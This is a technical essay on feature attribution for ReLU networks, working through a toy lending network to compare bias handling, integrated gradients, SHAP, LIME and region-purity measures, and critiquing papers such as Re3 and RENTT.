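The full-gradient assigns the biases to hidden units, so a loan officer would still have to work out what h2 stands for. For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the bias terms and pixel scores into one map, called FullGrad. A convolutional layer's bias terms have a spatial layout, so they can resize each layer's terms to the shape of the image and add them to the pixel scores. They describe this map as approximate. Removing the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed a VGG-16 network's output less than removing those ranked lowest by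 the other methods they tried. Taking absolute values had helped on the main benchmarks, but in a test that involved turning a handwritten 8 into a 3, FullGrad did poorly until they stopped taking them. This way of assigning biases to features doesn't work for tabular data, because columns in a table have no spatial layout.

Wang and colleagues instead distribute the intercept over the input features with an algorithm called bias backpropagation. It first divides the output bias among the units of the layer below. It then adds each unit's own bias term to its share, divides the totals among the units of the next layer down, and continues until it reaches the features. The features' shares add up exactly to the intercept.

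The shares depend on a rule, and Wang and colleagues offer three. Under one of them, a negative bias goes mostly to the inputs with the largest positive weighted values, and a positive bias goes mostly to those with the most negative ones. The reasoning is that the bias compensates for these values. A temperature setting controls how uneven the shares are. At the temperature of 1 that they used, this rule gives income about 1.2 of the lending network's intercept at (2, 0.5) and debt about 0.3, for totals of +3.2 and −1.2. At a very high temperature, each feature would get 0.75, for totals of +2.75 and −0.75. Both pairs of totals add up to the logit, and the network's weights give no reason to prefer either.

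Wang and colleagues support their method with pictures and the same digit test, on which it performed about as well as established methods. On ImageNet photographs, they found that more than half of the pixels with the strongest bias attributions were not among those that the gradient highlighted. This shows that the bias attributions differ from the gradient, but not that the method divides the bias correctly among the pixels.

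Later work has mostly kept the biases as explicit terms or removed them. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) writes the output as a linear function of the pixels and the biases, much like the full-gradient. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, devotes a section to bias gradients and calls for research on how to divide the bias terms among the input features. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) sets the explicit biases of its convolutional networks to zero, after finding that in some models the bias terms made up most of the difference between the top two predictions. The networks could still learn substitutes for biases from reliable features of the input, such as the edges of the image. In tabular data, a column that is 1 in nearly every row could serve the same purpose.

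Removing the biases makes coefficient times value add up exactly to the logit, as *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) points out, but it severely constrains a tabular model. A ReLU network without biases returns a logit of 0 when every input is 0, so the average applicant in standardised data would always have a 50% probability of repayment, even if 95% of the lender's customers repay. Doubling an applicant's distance from the average in every column would also double the logit. For most tabular models, it is better to keep the biases and report the intercept on its own line, with a breakdown by hidden unit for anyone who needs it. Dividing the intercept among the columns looks tidier, but the result depends on a rule the analyst chose.

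### Several classes and logit differences

With K classes, the softmax function gives class c the probability

p_c = e^(f_c) / (e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + … + e^(f_K))

Adding the same quantity g to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by e^g, so the probabilities don't change, even if g depends on the input. But the contributions to each logit do change.

To see how much, we can give the lending network two outputs, starting with the old logit for repayment and a constant 0 for default. We then add either 3·x2 or −2·x1 to both outputs. (A network can do this with two extra hidden units, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.) The table splits the repayment logit into its parts for the applicant at (2, 0.5).

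| Added to both logits | Income | Debt | Intercept | Repayment logit | Default logit | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | +2 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 88% |
| 3·x2 | +2 | 0 | +1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 88% |
| −2·x1 | −2 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −2.0 | −4.0 | 88% |

These three networks give every applicant the same probabilities. But someone looking only at the repayment logit would conclude that debt is irrelevant in one network and that a high income counts against the applicant in another. The usual training loss for classifiers depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine which of these networks training produces.

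Subtracting the default logit from the repayment logit removes the problem, because anything added to both logits cancels. The difference has coefficients (1, −3) and intercept 1.5 in all three networks. It is also easy to interpret, since f_c − f_k is the logarithm of p_c / p_k, the odds of class c against class k. A network with a single output, like the original lending network, already computes this difference. With three or more classes, the analyst has to choose which pair to compare, and a natural choice is the predicted class and the runner-up.

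Chu and colleagues define an interpretation of a network as the features that define its decision boundary. The boundary between two classes is where their logits are equal, so this definition also requires the coefficients of the difference between the two logits, rather than one class's row of A alone.

Even these coefficients may not describe a real boundary. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) explains that if the nearest boundary lies outside the input's region, the gradient may be perpendicular only to the extension of some other piece of boundary. For example, the formula for the lending network's low-debt wedge, 2·x1 − 2·x2 + 0.5, equals 0 on the line x2 = x1 + 0.25, which lies entirely outside the wedge. The coefficients still correctly describe how the logit changes for an applicant in that wedge, but they don't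 show which changes would turn an approval into a refusal.

### Re3's probability contributions

Many users would rather see contributions to a probability than to a logit. Re3 provides both. Barua and colleagues compute the probability contributions by applying the softmax Jacobian, the table of slopes of each probability with respect to each logit, to the logit contributions. Written out, the contribution of feature j to the probability of class c is

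p_c · (A_cj − Σ_k p_k·A_kj) · x_j

where A_cj is feature j's coefficient for class c and the sum is the average of its coefficients over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Adding the same amount to every class's coefficient raises both terms in the brackets equally, so the result doesn't change. This is a real advantage over contributions to a single logit. The formula still contains the raw value x_j, though, so the result depends on how the columns are centred.

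Barua and colleagues call these contributions exact. They are exact slopes multiplied by exact logit contributions, but they give only a first-order approximation of the probability, because the probability is a curved function of the logits and a slope describes a curve only near the point of measurement.

The applicant at (2, 0.5) has a repayment probability of 0.881. With two classes, the Jacobian multiplies each contribution to the logit difference by p(1 − p), which is 0.105 here, so income contributes 0.21 and debt −0.16. Barua and colleagues describe the contributions as combining the coefficients, the input values and the Jacobian. Their routine also takes the intercept as an input, but they don't describe a separate term for it. The terms add up to 0.21 if we include an intercept term of 0.16, and to 0.05 if we don't. Neither total is close to 0.881, or to the 0.381 by which the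 probability exceeds 50%.

For small changes, the approximation is reasonable. Moving from the baseline (1.5, 0.5) to (2, 0.5) raises the probability from 0.818 to 0.881, an increase of 0.063, which the Jacobian at the applicant estimates as 0.052. The approximation gets worse as the probability approaches 0 or 1, because p(1 − p) shrinks towards 0. An applicant at (4, 0.5) has the same coefficients and twice the income, so income's contribution to the logit doubles from 2 to 4, but its contribution to the probability falls from 0.21 to 0.07. It falls because the probability is already so close to 1 that a small change in the logit hardly moves it, but a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that income mattered less for this applicant.

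With two classes, the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect how features rank for a single applicant. But it varies between applicants, so it affects comparisons between them and gives uncertain predictions extra weight in averages over many rows.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced integrated gradients, a method that can exactly split the difference in probability between two inputs in the same region among their features. It takes one input as the baseline, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the other input, and multiplies each component of this average by the difference in the corresponding feature. Inside one region, the logit changes at a constant rate along this line, so with two classes, each feature's share of the change in probability equals its share of the change in the logit.

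If the baseline is (1.5, 0), its logit is 3.0 and its probability is 0.953. Moving from there to (2, 0.5) changes the logit by +0.5 through income and −1.5 through debt, and the probability falls by 0.072. Income contributes +0.036 to the change in probability and debt contributes −0.108, which sum to −0.072. With more classes there is no single factor to multiply by, but a program can compute the average numerically from the coefficients and the logits at the two ends of the line, without running the network again.

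## Explanations that compare inputs from different regions

The applicant at (2, 0.5) has a logit of 2.0, and the average applicant, at (0, 0), has a logit of 0.5. A lender who asks why the first applicant scores higher wants that difference of 1.5 split between income and debt. Multiplying the first applicant's coefficients, (1, −3), by the differences in income and debt gives +2 and −1.5, which add to only 0.5. The remaining 1.0 is the difference between the right-hand wedge's intercept and the average applicant's logit.

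Explanations from integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME can all draw on more than one region. The three methods give different numbers mainly because they evaluate the network at different points outside the applicant's region.

### Integrated gradients, cut at the boundaries

Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's difference from the baseline by its average slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. Here the line runs from (0, 0) to (2, 0.5), and the point a fraction t of the way along it is (2t, 0.5t). The sum at h1 is 1.5t at that point, so h1 is on from the start. The sum at h2 is 2.5t − 1, so h2 switches on at t = 0.4.

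| Part of the line | Share | Coefficients | Income | Debt | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.2), low-debt wedge | 40% | (2, −2) | +1.6 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| (0.8, 0.2) to (2, 0.5), right-hand wedge | 60% | (1, −3) | +1.2 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Whole line | 100% | | +2.8 | −1.3 | +1.5 |

Programs usually estimate the average from gradients at a limited number of points, so the estimate can give a region too much or too little weight. With four evenly spaced points, at t = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, two fall in each wedge. The estimate is then +3.0 for income and −1.25 for debt, and the total is 1.75 instead of 1.5.

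For a ReLU network, a program can avoid this error by cutting the line at every boundary. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) describe this approach in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Along the line, each first-layer sum z changes at a constant rate, so a unit whose sum has opposite signs at the two ends switches exactly once, at

t = z(x′) / (z(x′) − z(x))

For h2 this gives −1 / (−1 − 1.5) = 0.4. Between two neighbouring cuts, the first layer's mask is fixed, so the second layer's sums also change at a constant rate, and the same formula gives their switching points. The program repeats this for each layer, extracts the linear function for each piece, and weights its coefficients by the piece's length.

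Regions are convex, so the line can't leave a region and come back to it. A single hidden layer of m units cuts the line into at most m + 1 pieces. For the diabetes-survey network with hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 units, the limit is 17 · 9 · 5 = 765 pieces. Even in that worst case, one comparison takes about 2.5 million multiplications.

When there are two classes, the cuts also allow a difference in probability to be split exactly among the features, because the same-region calculation from the previous section works within each piece. The average applicant's probability of repayment is 0.62 and the other applicant's is 0.88. Across the two pieces, income contributes a total of +0.44 to this difference and debt contributes −0.18.

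A baseline on a boundary, such as (0, 0), causes no difficulty, because a single point has no length. But if the whole line runs along a boundary, as it does from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the result depends on the convention for units at zero. Counting h1 as on adds 2 to income's contribution and subtracts 2 from debt's. The total stays the same, so checking it wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Shapley values and SHAP

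The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to a prediction, we start from the baseline, switch the features one at a time to the applicant's values, and record how much each switch changes the output. The change from switching a feature depends on the order, so the feature's Shapley value is the average change over all orders.

| Order | Logits along the way | Income | Debt |
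|---|---|---|---|
| Income first, through (2, 0) | 0.5, 3.5, 2.0 | +3.0 | −1.5 |
| Debt first, through (0, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5, 2.0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Average | | +2.25 | −0.75 |

Debt's contribution is a little over half of what integrated gradients gave. The point (0, 0.5) lies in the low-income wedge, where debt has no effect, and the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 0.5) never enters that wedge.

Shapley values can depend on points outside a region even when both applicants are in it. The applicants at (1, 0.5) and (2, 1.5) are both in the right-hand wedge, with logits of 1.0 and −1.0. The line between them stays in the wedge, so integrated gradients gives the exact answer from the previous section for inputs in the same region, +1 for income and −3 for debt. Shapley values also use the mixed applicant at (1, 1.5), who has the first applicant's income and the second's debt. This point is in the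 high-debt wedge, where a higher income lowers the score, so the Shapley values are +0.5 for income and −2.5 for debt.

SHAP, a widely used family of tools, usually replaces the single baseline with many rows of background data. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, write the contribution of feature j among n features as

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

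The sum runs over all feature sets S that exclude j. In the marginal version, v(S) is the average output when the features in S take the applicant's values and the others take values from the background data. This is the same as computing Shapley values against each background row and averaging them. With (0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5) as the background rows, the applicant at (2, 0.5) gets about +1.38 for income and −0.38 for debt.

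The number of sets doubles with each added feature. A model with 16 features has 65,536 sets, and one with 57 features has about 1.4 × 10^17. General-purpose versions of SHAP therefore sample the sets, which makes their results partly random.

The marginal version also scores inputs that don't occur in the data. For example, the lender's records always show debt as the negative of income. An applicant at (1, −1) has a logit of 4.5, and one at (−1, 1) has a logit of 0.5. Integrated gradients compares them along the line where debt is the negative of income, and credits income and debt with 2 each. The Shapley calculation also scores a high earner with large debts at (1, 1), where h2 is on, and credits income with 1.5 and debt with 2.5. Because h2 is off for every applicant in the records, removing it would change none of their predictions, but it would change the Shapley values to 2 and 2.

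Filom and colleagues contrast the marginal version with a conditional one, which averages the output over people who share the applicant's values for the features in S. The conditional version stays closer to the data, but it is much harder to compute, and it can credit a feature that the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. They call the marginal version true to the model and the conditional version true to the data.

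### LIME's average over nearby regions

LIME generates altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model to the outputs, usually giving more weight to copies close to the original. It uses a neighbourhood of the input instead of a baseline, and the size of that neighbourhood determines which linear regions affect the explanation.

We can calculate this effect for the lending network in a simplified version of LIME. Suppose the copies are normally distributed around (2, 0.5), with the same standard deviation for income and debt, and all have equal weight. As the number of copies grows, the fitted coefficients approach the average of the network's coefficients across regions, weighted by each region's share of the copies.

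| Standard deviation of the copies | Copies in the right-hand wedge | Fitted income coefficient | Fitted debt coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | −3.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.86 | −2.57 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.70 | −2.11 |

A linear fit over a small enough neighbourhood therefore recovers the local linear function. If the neighbourhood is larger, the fit describes how the score varies among similar applicants, which may be useful, but its coefficients are not those of any region's linear function.

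Monke and colleagues found a similar dependence on settings in a network trained to compute |x|, which has a slope of −1 below zero and 1 above it. Depending on the parameters, LIME's values formed plateaus or a smooth S-shaped curve. Averaging the slopes over a bell-shaped neighbourhood produces such a curve.

### One formula for all regions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, derive a closed form for a large class of attributions of ReLU networks. They start with functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and choose an attribution for each. Weighted sums of these functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded space. If the attribution method is linear and small changes to the function change the attributions only slightly, these choices therefore determine the attributions for the whole network.

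Choosing the attributions for boxes amounts to choosing a measure μ for each feature and input. The measure says how much weight each part of the input space gets. For a ReLU network, the attribution of feature j is then

Σ_P μ(P) · (A_P · m_P + D_P)

where P runs over the regions, A_P and D_P are the region's coefficients and intercept, and m_P is its centre of mass under μ. The formula needs only one point per region because the average of a linear function over a region equals its value at the centre of mass.

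To get debt's attribution for the applicant at (2, 0.5), we could fix debt at 0.5 and spread the weight evenly over incomes from 0 to 2. A quarter of the weight falls in the low-income wedge, where the logit is 0.5. The rest falls in the right-hand wedge and is centred at (1.25, 0.5), where the logit is 1.25. The attribution is 0.25 · 0.5 + 0.75 · 1.25, or about 1.06. This is the average logit of applicants with a debt of 0.5 if their incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 2.

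This choice of measure gives the partial dependence plot, an older method that shows a model's average output at each value of one feature. If we treat income the same way, with debts spread evenly from 0 to 2, its attribution is 0.5. The two attributions don't add up to the logit or to any difference between logits. Taimeskhanov and Garreau deliberately drop the requirement that they do, which they call completeness, because they consider the usual axioms too restrictive.

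Integrated gradients doesn't fit the framework, because two networks with almost identical outputs can have very different slopes along a line. The sum includes every region with any weight, and a large network can have too many regions to list. But if the measure consists of a finite set of data rows, a program can average the network's outputs without listing the regions.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also prove that an attribution method must stay close to the gradient multiplied by the difference from the baseline if it is linear and complete, assigns zero to unused features, and responds only slightly to small changes in the model. The possible gap grows with the model's maximum curvature. They suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks, but as the smoothed network approaches the original, its curvature at the region boundaries increases and the bound grows without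 limit. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that methods agree when the baseline is in another region.

### Different contributions where the output is constant

In a flat region, such as the low-income wedge, every coefficient is zero and the output is constant. Filom and colleagues show that marginal Shapley values can still vary within such a region, so two applicants there can get different explanations. Their example is a network that computes ReLU(x1 − x2) for features between 0 and 1, the same calculation as h1 in the lending network. The output is 0 wherever x1 is smaller than x2.

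If the two features are independent and all values are equally common, their formula gives, in this flat region,

φ1 = (x1² − (1 − x2)²)/4 − 1/12

φ2 = ((1 − x2)² − x1²)/4 − 1/12

At (0, 0.2) the contributions are −0.24 and +0.08, and at (0.8, 1) they are +0.08 and −0.24. The output is 0 in both cases, and both pairs add up to −1/6, the difference from the average output. The contributions differ because the first person has an unusually low x1 and the second has an unusually high x2, each of which lowers the output compared with the population. The contributions are reasonable as a comparison with the population, but they give no information about the slope at either point.

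Since the formulas contain squares, the contributions are not linear within the region. Filom and colleagues contrast this with decision trees that divide the space into boxes by testing one feature at a time. For these trees, marginal Shapley values are constant within each cell of a grid, so a program can store them in a table. A ReLU network has slanted boundaries, so its Shapley values can't be stored this way. A program can store each region's coefficients and reuse them for every row in the region, but it must calculate the Shapley values separately for each row.

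Integrated gradients behaves similarly. With a baseline of (1, 0), where the output is 1, it attributes −0.83 to the first feature and −0.17 to the second at (0, 0.2), and −0.17 and −0.83 at (0.8, 1).

### Newer paths from baseline to input

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, treat this kind of variation as an error. They trained a small ReLU network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points, and its output was almost flat away from the decision boundary. They argue that points in the same flat area should get similar contributions. Integrated gradients gave some of these points much larger contributions than others because the straight line from the baseline to them ran mostly through areas where the output changed steeply.

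Their alternative, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, follows a path along which the output changes as little as possible in total. For data with few features, they approximate this path by connecting neighbouring sample points and searching for the shortest route. They also propose a new axiom requiring the absolute values of the contributions to add up to the absolute difference in output. They state that a path method satisfies this axiom if and only if its path is a geodesic, a shortest path by their measure of length.

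This cannot be true in general. Suppose a model computes x1 − 3·x2 + 1.5 everywhere, where x1 is income and x2 is debt. From (1.5, 0) to (2, 0.5), every path attributes +0.5 to income and −1.5 to debt. The absolute values add up to 2, but the output changes by only 1, so no path satisfies the axiom. Under the axiom, an explanation effectively cannot show that income helped an applicant and debt hurt them, which a lender often needs to know.

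The shortest path may not be unique either. In the lending network, the logit never falls along the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 0.5), so the line's length by this measure is 1.5, the smallest possible. The route that changes debt first also has length 1.5, but it attributes +1.5 to income and 0 to debt, while the straight line attributes +2.8 to income and −1.3 to debt. The explanation depends on which route the search finds. Salek and Enguehard tested the method on the half-moons and on photographs, so its value for real tabular data is unclear.

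*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) describes both SHAP and integrated gradients as path methods. SHAP reveals each feature's value in a single jump, while integrated gradients moves through individual inputs along a line. The paper's method, Reveal-IG, starts with the full range of values for each feature in the training data and gradually concentrates on the values of the row being explained. At each stage it computes the model's average output and splits the change in this average among the features. The paper tests the method on tabular data, where it needs only the model's outputs and so also works for tree ensembles.

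In one test with two features, Murphy and Shrestha moved a bump in the model's output in a circle around the baseline and recorded the contributions at the fixed point (1, 1). The bump was always far from this point, but the contributions from integrated gradients changed considerably when the bump crossed the line between the baseline and the point. This effect, which they call a shadow, was weaker but still present in Reveal-IG. They report that in image classification and tabular regression, Reveal-IG led on measures that account for a contribution's sign and was competitive on the others.

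A shadow is a problem if the explanation is supposed to describe the model's behaviour near an applicant, but less clearly so if it is supposed to explain how the score changes between two applicants, since the regions between them help determine how that change is divided among the features. Reveal-IG also draws each feature's value separately, as marginal SHAP does, so it too would score applicants with high incomes and large debts even if the lender has never had such applicants.

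### How closely exact contributions agree with LIME and SHAP

Barua and colleagues compared Re3 with LIME and SHAP on five tabular data sets. For each method, they averaged every feature's contributions over the test rows, then compared the resulting feature rankings. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Each cell lists three values, for networks with one, two and three hidden layers.

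| Data set | Features | Re3 and LIME | Re3 and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 1.00, 0.80, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 0.92, 0.96, 0.92 | 0.75, 0.82, 0.75 |
| Phone motion sensors | 6 | 0.77, 0.88, 0.77 | 0.77, 0.94, 0.77 |
| Diabetes survey | 16 | 0.90, 0.87, 0.84 | 0.97, 0.98, 0.92 |
| Spam e-mail | 57 | 0.60, 0.61, 0.48 | 0.84, 0.85, 0.79 |

They also report NDCG, which emphasises the top of the ranking and was between 0.86 and 1.00 in every comparison. NDCG can be high even for poor rankings, so these scores are less impressive than they sound. If four features have importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, ranking them in reverse order still scores about 0.75 under the usual formula.

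Barua and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that Re3 reliably identifies the important features, but I think it shows only that the methods often produce similar rankings on these data sets. Methods can agree on the ranking and still differ on the contributions. In the lending example, coefficient times value, integrated gradients and Shapley values all rank income above debt for the applicant at (2, 0.5), so their rank correlation is perfect, but debt's contribution ranges from −1.5 to −0.75. Disagreement wouldn't prove Re3 wrong either, because its coefficients are correct by algebra, and LIME and SHAP answer different questions.

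Another test compared the average importance of the top features with that of the bottom ones, and the differences were significant on most data sets. But a difference is expected, because the features were grouped by importance. On every data set except iris, the test used the top five and bottom five features. The two groups therefore share three of the seven features in the wheat data and four of the six in the phone data.

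Monke and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion from a similar comparison. They treated RENTT's contributions, coefficient times value, as the ground truth and compared them with the results of LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, which fixes the features at the applicant's values one after another, in a single order. The typical difference from RENTT's contributions, relative to average importance, was between 153% and 549% on regression tasks and between about 1,700% and 10,400% on classification tasks.

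Much of this gap comes from the choice of baseline. Monke and colleagues scaled every feature to between 0 and 1, so RENTT's contributions compare each row with one where every feature is 0. SHAP and BreakDown compare the row's prediction with the average prediction. In the network trained on |x|, RENTT's intercept is 0 and SHAP's is 0.5. At x = 0.2, RENTT assigns x a contribution of +0.2, and SHAP assigns it −0.3. Both are correct, since the output is 0.2 more than zero and 0.3 less than average. For a linear model, the two contributions differ by the coefficient times the feature's mean, which is the same for every row.

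Monke and colleagues recognise that the intercept dominates the difference in their two simple examples, but they choose not to correct for it because they regard it as part of how each method explains a prediction. This choice is defensible for measuring how far the outputs differ, but it doesn't justify their conclusion that the other methods fail to reproduce the truth. They also warn that such comparisons can favour one's preferred definition of importance, and that a low average importance inflates the percentages. On classification tasks, different units may also widen the gap, because RENTT's contributions add up to the logit, while general-purpose tools often explain the probability.

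The other test needs no ground truth. It runs each method on a network and on the equivalent decision tree, which should give the same explanations. BreakDown's explanations usually differed by less than 5% on regression tasks, but by over 200% on several classification tasks. LIME's and SHAP's also differed, by up to 277%. These methods use only inputs and outputs, which were the same for both models, so the discrepancies must come from random sampling or from how the experiment connected the models to the tools, not from the models' internal structure.

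Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with two Shapley-based methods, Shapley Effects and SAGE, on whole-model importance. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none. For the rankings from RENTT and Shapley Effects, alpha was 0.98 on one diabetes data set, 0.20 on California house prices and −0.41 on forest cover types. The high agreement in Re3's experiments may therefore not hold on other data.

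RENTT produced local explanations in 0.02 to 0.04 seconds, 300 to 500 times faster than LIME and 1,800 to 7,500 times faster than SHAP. LIME and SHAP are slower because they have to run the network on many altered inputs.

### Stability across random seeds

Barua and colleagues also explained 15 test rows from each data set 50 times, with a different random seed each time, using networks with three hidden layers. They measured how well the rankings from different runs agreed and how often the top feature changed.

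| Data set | LIME: rank correlation | SHAP: rank correlation | LIME: top-feature changes | SHAP: top-feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.68 | 0.94 | 302 | 60 |
| Wheat seeds | 0.67 | 0.92 | 276 | 84 |
| Phone motion sensors | 0.67 | 0.81 | 233 | 108 |
| Diabetes survey | 0.73 | 0.72 | 390 | 160 |
| Spam e-mail | 0.09 | 0.51 | 648 | 419 |

On every data set, Re3 had a correlation of 1.000 and no changes. On the spam data, two LIME runs on the same e-mail produced almost unrelated rankings, so relying on a single LIME explanation is risky. Averaging over many e-mails cancels some of this noise, which helps to explain why LIME's overall ranking still had a correlation of 0.48 with Re3's.

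Re3 gets a perfect score, however, because it has no random step. A program that always listed the columns in alphabetical order would get the same score, and so would LIME with a fixed seed. The test shows that repeating the calculation on one trained network gives the same answer, which is useful for audits, but it doesn't show that a retrained network would have similar coefficients.

For the lender whose records always show debt as the negative of income, training could produce either the lending network or a network that computes 4·ReLU(x1) + 0.5. The two networks' logits match for every applicant in the records. For the applicant at (1, −1), Re3 would report coefficients of (2, −2) for the first network and (4, 0) for the second, and each network's coefficients would be the same under all 50 seeds.

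## Measuring region purity and the spread of data over regions

The network applies the same formula to every row in a linear region. A lender can compare that formula's scores with what applicants later did when the region contains hundreds of them, but has almost nothing to compare when it contains only one. Anyone who checks a network region by region therefore needs to know how many rows each region contains and to what extent those rows belong to the same class.

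### Purity in true labels and in predicted classes

The purity of a region is the share of its rows that belong to its most common class. To describe a whole network, we can average purity over the occupied regions and weight each region by its number of rows:

average purity = Σ_r (n_r / N) · purity(r)

Here n_r is the number of rows in region r, and N is the number of rows in the data set. Purity is a count divided by n_r, so n_r cancels, and the average is the share of all rows that belong to the most common class in their region. This is also the accuracy of a lookup table that predicts a region's most common class for every row in it.

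Suppose that 20 invented applicants fall into the four wedges of the lending network, which predicts repayment when the logit is positive.

| Wedge | Applicants | Repaid | Purity, true labels | Predicted to repay | Purity, predicted classes | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 10 | 9 | 90% | 10 | 100% | 9 |
| High income | 6 | 3 | 50% | 3 | 50% | 6 |
| Low income | 3 | 2 | 67% | 3 | 100% | 2 |
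| High debt | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| All, weighted by size | 20 | 14 | 75% | 16 | 85% | 18 |

Purity in predicted classes depends only on the network and on where the applicants lie, whereas purity in true labels also depends on whether they repaid. The low-debt and low-income formulas are positive throughout their wedges, so the network predicts repayment for everyone there. Even if half of those applicants defaulted, purity in predicted classes would stay at 100% there.

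The network classifies 18 of the 20 applicants correctly, or 90%, although average purity in true labels is only 75%. The difference comes from the high-income wedge, where the formula is positive for the three who repaid and negative for the three who defaulted. This wedge has the lowest purity of the four because purity does not take the formula into account.

### The 70% rule and the iris regions

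Re3 gives a region a class label if at least 70% of its rows belong to one class. Barua and colleagues illustrate the rule with the 30 test flowers of the iris data, which cover three species. They seem to count true labels, since they discuss misclassified flowers inside regions with more than one class.

With two hidden layers, the largest region was 90% virginica and the next largest was 83% versicolor. With three hidden layers, the largest region held only setosas, but the next largest had a purity of 60%, too low for a label. The counts below follow from the percentages and region sizes in the paper. The last column gives the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a population share estimated from a small sample.

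| Hidden layers | Most common species | Flowers of that species | Purity | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | virginica | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 2 | versicolor | 5 of 6 | 83% | 44% to 97% |
| 3 | setosa | 8 of 8 | 100% | 68% to 100% |
| 3 | versicolor or virginica | 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% |

All four intervals include 70%, so these flowers can't show which regions would pass the rule in a larger sample. Even if all its rows are of one class, a region needs at least nine rows before the lower limit rises above 70%. The intervals are also slightly optimistic, because the most common class is picked after looking at the rows.

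Barua and colleagues describe the 60% region as a zone of confusion, but it holds only two flowers outside its most common species. The smaller network's two mixed regions also hold two such flowers in total. If all the other regions are pure, as the paper's description suggests, average purity is 28 of 30, or 93%, for both networks. Barua and colleagues also report that petal measurements in the 60% region contributed negatively for versicolor and positively for virginica, so the formula there may separate the two species quite well, as the lending network's formula does in the high-income wedge.

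### Region counts, overlap and coverage

Barua and colleagues trained on 80% of each data set and tested on the other 20%. They counted the regions that contain training rows, and how many of the regions that contain test rows were among them. They also measured coverage for the largest region and for the C largest regions, where C is the number of classes. Coverage is the share of test rows in those regions. Each cell below lists the values for networks with one, two and three hidden layers.

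| Data set | Regions with training rows | Test regions without training rows | Test rows in the largest region | Test rows in the C largest regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 12, 17, 35 | 0 of 8, 1 of 8, 2 of 11 | 47%, 33%, 27% | 80%, 70%, 57% |
| Wheat seeds | 26, 33, 52 | 2 of 15, 1 of 14, 8 of 25 | 19%, 29%, 17% | 55%, 60%, 38% |
| Phone motion sensors | 66, 116, 1,226 | 2 of 58, 3 of 91, 86 of 722 | 13%, 7%, 4% | 23%, 14%, 7% |
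| Diabetes survey | 14, 30, 1,456 | 0 of 14, 0 of 29, 77 of 1,035 | 67%, 22%, 5% | 88%, 43%, 11% |
| Spam e-mail | 195, 357, 1,981 | 6 of 139, 36 of 207, 235 of 507 | 11%, 16%, 4% | 17%, 26%, 8% |

The data spread over far more regions in the three-layer networks, but depth may not be the main reason. The one-layer networks have 8 hidden units, the two-layer networks have layers of 8 and 4 units, and the three-layer networks have layers of 16, 8 and 4. Going from two layers to three therefore also doubles the size of the first layer and raises the total from 12 units to 28.

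The region counts that Barua and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that the complexity of the data influences these counts more than the architecture does. Among the three-layer networks, the largest count is 57 times the smallest, but on the diabetes survey alone, moving from one hidden layer to three multiplied the count by 104.

Barua and colleagues also treat a large overlap between training and test regions as a sign that the network generalises well. On the spam data, 96% of the test regions also held training rows when the network had one hidden layer, but only 54% did when it had three. Yet they report that their deeper networks were more accurate on the test sets, so a falling overlap needn't mean worse predictions.

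Overlap also counts a region with one row the same as a region with thousands. The 235 unseen regions in the spam data contain at least 235 of the roughly 920 test e-mails, or about a quarter. The 77 unseen regions in the diabetes survey might contain as few as 77 of the 50,736 test respondents. The share of test rows in unseen regions would be more useful than the share of regions. The network's formula in an unseen region is exact for the test rows there, but no training row shares it.

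Coverage has a similar limitation, because it doesn't involve classes. With one hidden layer, two regions contain 88% of the diabetes test rows. Barua and colleagues describe these rows as clustering around the two main classes, but both regions could consist mostly of people without diabetes. The researchers also cite the overlap and coverage figures as evidence of "class-coherent regions", which those figures can't provide.

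### How often rows share a region

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, summarise the spread of data in one number, the redundancy ratio:

redundancy ratio = (n − m) / n

Here n is the number of rows and m is the number of regions they occupy. The ratio is 0 when every row has its own region and approaches 1 when a large data set falls into a few regions. If every region holds two rows, the ratio is 50%, even though every row shares its region with another. The paper's conclusion therefore incorrectly describes the ratio as the proportion of rows that share a region.

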